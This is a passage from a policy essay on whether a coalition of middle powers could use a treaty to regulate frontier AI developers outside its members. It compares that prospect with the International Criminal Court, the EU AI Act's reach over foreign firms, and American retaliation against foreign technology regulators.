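A company from a non-party state that trains a banned model at home has none of the usual legal links to the member states. Its own state allows the training, which may not have harmed anyone elsewhere. A soldier who shoots prisoners in a member state, by contrast, breaks a rule that already binds him, and the Rome Statute mainly adds another court that can enforce it. An AI agreement would have to create both the rule and the authority to enforce it.

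Morris's objection that a treaty cannot take away an outsider's rights is therefore much stronger against a training ban than against the ICC. Y could delegate its existing right to try the soldier, but it has no existing right to control research in X that it could delegate.

One could argue that a non-party state already has a duty to regulate its developers. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) base such a duty on the precautionary principle, under which governments should not wait for scientific certainty before preventing serious or irreversible harm. They argue that this is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it requires states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. Older law also forbids states to let activities on their territory harm a neighbour. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada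 responsible for smoke from a smelter that was damaging farms in the United States.

If Druzin and colleagues are right, the members could tell X that it already had the obligation they were asking it to meet. That would help in diplomacy and make sanctions easier to defend. But Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate exactly what the precautionary principle requires. A general duty to reduce a risk doesn't require X to stop training at 10^24 operations, and X might prefer licensing or safety tests. The duty falls on X, not on the company, and it gives no foreign regulator authority over either. In the smelter case, Canada had agreed to the arbitration.

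The UN Security Council could impose a limit on every country without asking each to join a treaty. In 2004 it ordered all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of terrorists and other private groups. A similar resolution could require a non-party state to control its developers. This would be useful against a small country trying to attract developers from elsewhere, but not against the United States or China if they objected, because either can veto the resolution.

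### European rules for foreign developers

The European Union's AI Act took effect in August 2024. Article 2 covers any company that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Act also applies when a foreign system's output is used in the EU, even if nobody sells the system there. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) gives the example of a European company that hires a foreign recruitment firm. If the firm uses AI to assess applicants, that AI has to comply. The output rule stops European companies from avoiding the Act by sending work abroad. The EU has not tried to forbid training in other countries.

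The output rule covers AI systems, meaning finished tools such as the one that assesses applicants. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which begin when they put a model on the European market. A company that trains a model in California and never offers it to anyone in Europe does not have those duties.

*First Analysis of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) doubts that the rule covering AI systems whose output is used in the EU will always be predictable or practical, especially for a foreign supplier who may not know where customers will use the results. It also notes that foreign providers must appoint a representative in the EU, which gives regulators someone on their own territory to contact.

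The EU had already applied its competition law to foreign companies in much the same way, as *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) noted while the Act was still a draft. American states do this too. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) reports that California's AI laws apply based on where the users are, not where the company is registered. One covers systems that are publicly accessible in California and have more than a million monthly users. An American developer would therefore struggle to argue that such a rule is illegitimate in principle, since it faces one at home.

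The Act's rules for the most advanced models come closest to regulating training abroad. The European Commission, the EU's executive, says providers must notify it when they learn that a model they are developing will be among the most advanced. They must also assess and reduce the large-scale risks such a model could pose. A developer in X may therefore have to tell the Commission about a training run before selling anything, because it intends to enter the European market.

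The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, examine models, order corrections and have a model taken off the market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). That delay does not affect the powers over model developers.

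Enforcement has begun with formal requests for information, which the AI Office first sent to developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described safety incidents at AI companies as the first test of the new powers. On 24 November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about such incidents. Both companies are American, so the EU is already using its authority over developers based outside the EU.

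The EU has few people for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that the Office have at least 160 people supervising these models by 2030. After the OpenAI incident, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

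Most other middle powers have not used the authority they have. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compared the rules in the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU required developers to have their models evaluated. Schwab and colleagues conclude that governments can fill many of these gaps in their own law before they agree on a treaty. That seems right, since a country doesn't need any other country's permission to regulate what companies sell within its borders. A treaty would help by making the rules consistent and letting members share inspectors and evidence.

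Market rules may also affect the training itself, though researchers disagree about how much. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that a company can sell the same model everywhere and only add paperwork for European customers. The opposing argument is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that making a separate version for each market would cost too much. If the opposing argument is right, Europe's rules could influence a training run in X even if no one claims that European law applies there.

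### When the subject is a company

The Court needs the accused in the courtroom, but a regulator can fine a company without arresting anyone. It can collect the fine from the company's bank accounts or customers in a member state, or block its service. This makes an AI agreement easier to enforce than the Rome Statute against any developer that wants to do business with members. But a company can sell its assets in member states and leave the market, leaving the regulator little to seize.

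A treaty normally binds states, which then have to pass laws that bind companies. EU regulations are unusual because, as *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) points out, they apply directly to companies operating in the single market. The EU can do this because its members gave it the power to make laws. Members of a looser AI agreement would each have to write its rules into national law, and a developer could look for the member with the weakest version.

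The developer in X could also split its business, owning the model through one subsidiary, training it through another and selling it through a third in Y. Y can regulate the seller, but the seller may have no control over the training and little money of its own. To stop the developer from keeping its assets out of Y's reach this way, the agreement would have to hold the whole group responsible and base fines on the group's turnover.

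The penalties need not be criminal. A regulator can fine a company that fails to test a model or file a report, and it doesn't have to prove that anyone intended harm. This lower standard suits rules meant to prevent accidents, and it avoids putting an engineer in the same legal category as a war criminal. MIRI would also have members arrest researchers who cross the members' red lines, including those who move to a non-party state to continue. Members can justify arresting their own citizens, but arresting a citizen of X who worked only in X would raise the same problem as the training ban.

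Complementarity could work well for companies if X regulates them seriously. The members could accept X's tests and inspections in place of their own. Developers would avoid a second inspection, and X would have a reason to raise its standards. But someone would have to judge whether X's system is good enough, and X would probably dislike leaving that to a body created by a treaty it had not joined.

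Some frontier developers may be state bodies, or companies working for their government. If X's army trains the model, other countries' courts will usually refuse to hear a case against the army, because states are generally immune from foreign lawsuits over their official acts. The EU's AI Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes. A secret military project would sell nothing in Y and rent nothing in Z, so the members would have no practical way to bind it legally unless X agreed to limits.

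## Would such an AI agreement survive the pressure the Court has faced?

The Court outlasted one American campaign against it and is still working under another. A middle-power AI agreement would have better tools than the Court but a harder job. No such agreement exists yet, so any prediction about one has to be inferred from the Court's history and from how Washington now treats foreign technology regulators.

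### What would be harder

The Court can do much of its work among its members, even without the United States. A coalition of middle powers would have few frontier AI developers within its borders, so it would have little to do unless it could influence developers elsewhere.

The Court also acts after a crime, so it can wait years for a suspect to lose power. A limit on dangerous training has to work before the training run ends. MIRI argues that a single reckless project outside an agreement could cancel out every member's caution. If that is right, covering nine out of ten developers would not be nearly enough. Partial coverage is more useful against ordinary harms. For example, a rule requiring developers to test their models for hacking ability still helps even if one company escapes it.

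The Rome Statute took almost four years to enter into force, which would be far too slow for AI. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months and notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. Governments could save time by applying an agreement provisionally from the day they sign it, which treaty law allows. The Rome Statute's amendment rules would also be far too slow for an AI agreement, which would need to change quickly because developers keep getting more capability out of the same amount of computing. MIRI's draft lets a technical body change the limits immediately, for 30 days, unless the governing council objects.

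Washington would also have more to lose from an AI agreement than from the Court. The Court might one day try a few Americans, but an AI agreement would restrict an industry that the US government sees as a source of national power. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, made a similar point about Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests new models. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, he argued that Washington increasingly treats its AI lead as a security asset. A network of foreign institutes that relies on early access to American models could therefore look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad, and a treaty body that could issue fines would look even more like one.

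### What would be easier

An AI regulator would not need its members to arrest anyone, which several of the Court's members have refused to do. It would also have only a handful of companies to watch, and most of them want customers in member states.

Restricting market access would work badly against open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Brookings notes that Chinese open-weight models are close to the frontier and cost very little to obtain. The agreement's members can't recall a model once people have copies, and its developer may have few sales to lose.

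The members might also control equipment that frontier developers need, an advantage the Court has never had over its opponents. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines used for the most advanced chips. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung share the market for high-bandwidth memory with the American company Micron.

But stopping these exports would leave existing chips and factories running. MIRI points out that chips wear out and become obsolete, so the pressure would grow, though probably over years. Washington could also retaliate quickly, since its export rules already cover some chip-making equipment made abroad with American technology. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, accepts that the leverage is real but calls using it "economically suicidal". Brookings advises against using the equipment to apply pressure, though it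 thinks mutual dependence gives both sides a reason for restraint. The equipment is therefore probably more useful for discouraging American retaliation than for stopping a training run.

### How Washington treats foreign technology regulators

Washington has fought the European Union's digital rules even though they cover business done in Europe.

In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreign officials, saying it was "unacceptable" for them to demand that American platforms adopt global content moderation policies (TIME, *New U.S. Visa Restrictions Target Foreign Officials Over Social Media ‘Censorship’*). On 23 December the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States (Bahgat 2025, *US bans ex-EU commissioner, others over social media rules*). The most prominent was Thierry Breton, formerly the EU's top technology regulator, who called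 the ban a "witch hunt". The other four, Imran Ahmed, Clare Melford, Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg, were campaigners against disinformation and online hate. The State Department also threatened to extend the list, according to TechRepublic's *US Imposes Visa Bans on Five Europeans Over Alleged Pressure*.

The State Department used a part of immigration law that excludes people whose presence could seriously harm American foreign policy. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *State Department imposes visa sanctions for alleged censorship* notes that anyone on the list who enters the country may face removal.

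A visa ban is much milder than the sanctions on the Court's judges, because it doesn't freeze a person's money or make banks wary of dealing with them. But Breton had left office more than a year before he was banned, so a regulator can't assume that the risk ends with the job. An AI inspector would probably face a visa ban first, and the president could then try the emergency powers he used against the Court.

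Inspectors could also be accused of stealing technology, an accusation nobody makes against judges. In July 2026 the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said that European measures against Google amounted to "forced technology transfer and intellectual property theft", according to USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026). Inspectors who examine an unreleased AI model would see secrets at least as valuable as Google's.

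Trade penalties could do more damage than visa bans. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip sales against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. The following month, according to The Hill, the EU held off on fining Google while it waited for Washington to cut tariffs on European cars. The EU imposed the fine a few days later.

In December 2025 American officials refused to lower steel and aluminium tariffs unless the EU relaxed some of its technology rules. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, rejected the idea (Bloomberg Government's *EU Pushes Back Against US Effort to Change Bloc’s Tech Rules* (2025)). The US Trade Representative's office then threatened fees or restrictions on foreign services. It named European companies that had enjoyed free access to the American market, including the French AI developer Mistral (Accounting Today's *US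 threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*).

The EU fined Google again on 23 July 2026, this time €890 million for breaking its Digital Markets Act. The next day Trump announced a formal investigation of European trade practices, which could lead to new tariffs (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026)). The Commission said it wanted to calm the dispute (Euronews' *EU seeks dialogue with US as tensions rise after Google fine* (2026)). These threats seem to have delayed one fine slightly, but they did not prevent either. They also do not reliably predict what Washington will do, since Trump has carried out some tariff threats and retreated from others (Transport Topics' *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine*).

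Leicht expects AI developers to ask the American government for help whenever a European rule becomes a real burden. Google publicly thanked the administration after the July fine, which suggests that big companies do seek this help. But by late 2026 the EU's AI Office had mostly asked developers for information, so nobody yet knows whether it would back down over a costly order. Most other middle powers have smaller markets than the EU and would find it harder to hold out alone.

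### Pressing the members one by one

In the Bush years, Washington sought Article 98 agreements with the Court's members separately, and it already handles digital rules in much the same way. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank that favours retaliation against foreign digital rules, notes that South Korea promised in its trade deal with the United States not to discriminate against American companies in digital policy. An AI rule that treated every developer alike might not break that promise, but it would fall mainly on American and Chinese companies, so Washington could easily call it discriminatory.

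In April 2026 Greer told Congress he hoped for "outcomes" on digital rules from South Korea, Australia and the EU, according to The Korea Times (2026). Even EU membership only partly protects a government from US pressure. In June Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on goods from EU countries planning new taxes on digital services (Law360, *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*).

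The United States also leads Pax Silica, an initiative on AI supply chains with 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter, which Brookings describes. Under the draft, countries could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Its immediate target was a rival Chinese organisation, but the wording did not mention China and could also cover a middle-power treaty. Reuters could not establish whether the State Department would send the letter. Such a rule would go further than an Article 98 agreement, which let a country stay in the Court.

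In an online discussion of the 2025 middle-power proposal, a critic argued that although members would absorb retaliation together, the United States could press them individually and make early defection attractive. A co-author called this a good point and said there had not been time to address it in the first version. He suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect, but thought the agreement would ultimately need governments that were deeply convinced of the danger of superintelligence. It would be hard to tempt a leader with a trade deal if they believed that even the best outcome of superintelligence would end their state's independence.

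Heavy penalties seem to be the weaker part of this reply. They would discourage governments from joining, and members would have to impose them on a fellow member that the United States had just threatened. The Court's members have not seriously punished one another even for ignoring arrest warrants.

Conviction is more promising, since Kelley found that some governments refused Article 98 agreements on principle. But most of those governments lost little by refusing, and a few rich members could have covered the first cuts in military aid. The EU alone sold the United States more than €500 billion in goods in 2024, and no solidarity fund could make up for losing a large part of those sales.

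A coalition that relied on restricting exports of chip-making equipment would also be more fragile than the Court. If the Netherlands alone gave in and kept exporting ASML's machines, the coalition would lose its most powerful tool. Washington needed many Article 98 agreements because each protected Americans in only one country, but it might need only one or two defections to weaken this coalition.

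Governments would also have respectable reasons to leave the agreement. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a paper from Chatham House, a British policy institute, recommends four strategies. One is to share sovereignty with other countries, but another is to align with one of the AI superpowers. Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that middle powers secure access to frontier AI and build factories, robots and other infrastructure that complement it. Leicht thinks the middle-power proposal offers "great rewards for defection" and no way for members to back down. He would rather middle powers invest in defences against AI misuse, which they can do without anyone else's agreement.

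### When inspectors depend on the companies they inspect

The Court ran into difficulty because it used an American company's software for its email and evidence. An AI inspectorate would depend on American companies much more. It would need access to their models to test them, and it might also rent their cloud services to run the tests and use their models to analyse the results. A hostile American government could then interrupt an inspection through these companies, without sanctioning any inspectors.

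Something similar happened in June 2026, though Washington acted out of concern for security, not in retaliation for inspections. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the EU access to its Mythos model early that month, after weeks of negotiation. The EU lost access days later under that month's export directive, which also shut out foreign safety institutes and lasted less than three weeks.

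In September Anthropic did not give Britain's AI Security Institute its Mythos 5.1 model to test before release, although comparable American organisations received it. This was the first time the institute had missed a major model, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by TNW. Anthropic has not explained why. At about the same time, the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, so this could be a single decision and not a new policy.

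The British institute depends on companies' goodwill, and one critic said this meant it "has no teeth". The EU's AI Office is in a stronger position because it can demand access by law. But if American law forbade an American company to comply, the company would have to break American or European law, or leave the European market. It would probably obey Washington, which can prosecute its executives and control its exports.

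The University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such a guarantee would protect inspectors if a company changed its mind. Washington could still break its own promise, but doing so would be more embarrassing.

An inspectorate can protect the rest of its work at a reasonable cost. It could keep its evidence on servers the members own, run its tests on its own computers and use open-weight models for the analysis. It would still need American chips. Brookings points out that Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI models for robots and industry, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia processors, which leaves it exposed to American controls. Brookings advises stockpiling chips, which suits an inspectorate particularly well because testing a model takes far less computing than training one.

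None of this would replace access to the model itself. If a company withheld a model, the inspectors could only advise member governments to block it, and those governments would hesitate if their hospitals and businesses already relied on the company's older models.

### Design choices

The table lists the main choices for a coalition that expects retaliation. Its entries are inferences from the Court's experience and the disputes over digital rules.

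| Choice | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Claim authority over training in non-party states | Covers the most dangerous work | Weak legal basis, and the strongest American grievance |
| Claim authority over what outside developers sell to members | Firm legal basis, and covers most commercial models | Misses unreleased models and still invites trade penalties |
| Exempt outside developers | Least retaliation | Leaves out most frontier development |
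| Give inspectors independent infrastructure | They can keep working if suppliers leave | Costs money and cannot replace access to models |
| Share the costs of retaliation | Harder to press exposed members individually | Rich members pay most, and large trade losses remain |
| Leave room for later accession | A superpower can join without a new treaty | Members may weaken the rules in advance to attract it |

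Regulating sales looks like the best of the first three choices. A full exemption would defeat most of the agreement's purpose, and the Court's exemption for aggression did not bring the United States, Russia or China into the Court.

Sharing costs would work best for small members. Other members of the Court could easily have replaced the aid that Dominica lost. Larger economies would benefit more from a promise to respond jointly to tariffs than from compensation.

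Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, so that members can respond if an outsider suddenly catches up with them. That suits a treaty between the leading AI powers. Middle powers under pressure would be better off with the one year's notice that the Rome Statute requires, because it gives their governments time to reconsider. Hungary appears to have changed its mind about leaving the Court during its notice year.

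Joining later should be easy and possible in stages. An outsider could start by sharing test results or reporting incidents, and members could accept the outsider's own inspections if those were good enough. Under MIRI's proposal, newcomers would also get access to the coalition's computing clusters, but a coalition of middle powers would have much less computing power to share than one led by the United States and China.

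### With or without the superpowers first

Scher and colleagues want the agreement to start with the United States and China because most frontier development happens there. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably take a couple of years to catch up. By the same reasoning, a halt among middle powers alone would gain almost no time. Scher and colleagues expect nearly every other state to join the two superpowers, because so many depend on them for trade and technology. Such an agreement would also start without a superpower trying to destroy it.

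The obvious difficulty is getting both governments to agree. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not yet exist. Chatham House calls global governance of AI a "non-starter" without the United States and its companies, but urges middle powers to cooperate with each other in the meantime.

The middle-power proposal starts from countries that would suffer from a disaster they could not control. It would delay the trade measures until the coalition was large enough to use them, so that early members would not antagonise a superpower for nothing. It predicts that as the coalition grew, each superpower could gain an advantage over the other by joining. This might work if leaders in Washington and Beijing were already worried about superintelligence. But if they thought it was only a few years away and would bring total victory, they might accept almost any economic cost to build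 it first.

The author who answered the critics accepted that risk, hoping that extreme economic measures would slow the superpowers' programmes and give middle powers time to prepare a military deterrent. Japan, South Korea and most of Europe seem unlikely to prepare to threaten an ally that protects them, and a plan that ends in military threats gives them another reason to leave early.

The Court's founders could go ahead without the United States because the Court had useful work to do in its member states. Middle powers could do the same with rules on testing, incident reports and the AI models that companies sell to them. Such an agreement would probably survive American pressure, although some members might sign side deals that weakened it. A ban on training models in non-member countries would probably not survive if the middle powers tried to impose it alone. Even if their coalition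 held together, they would have no reliable way to stop the training.
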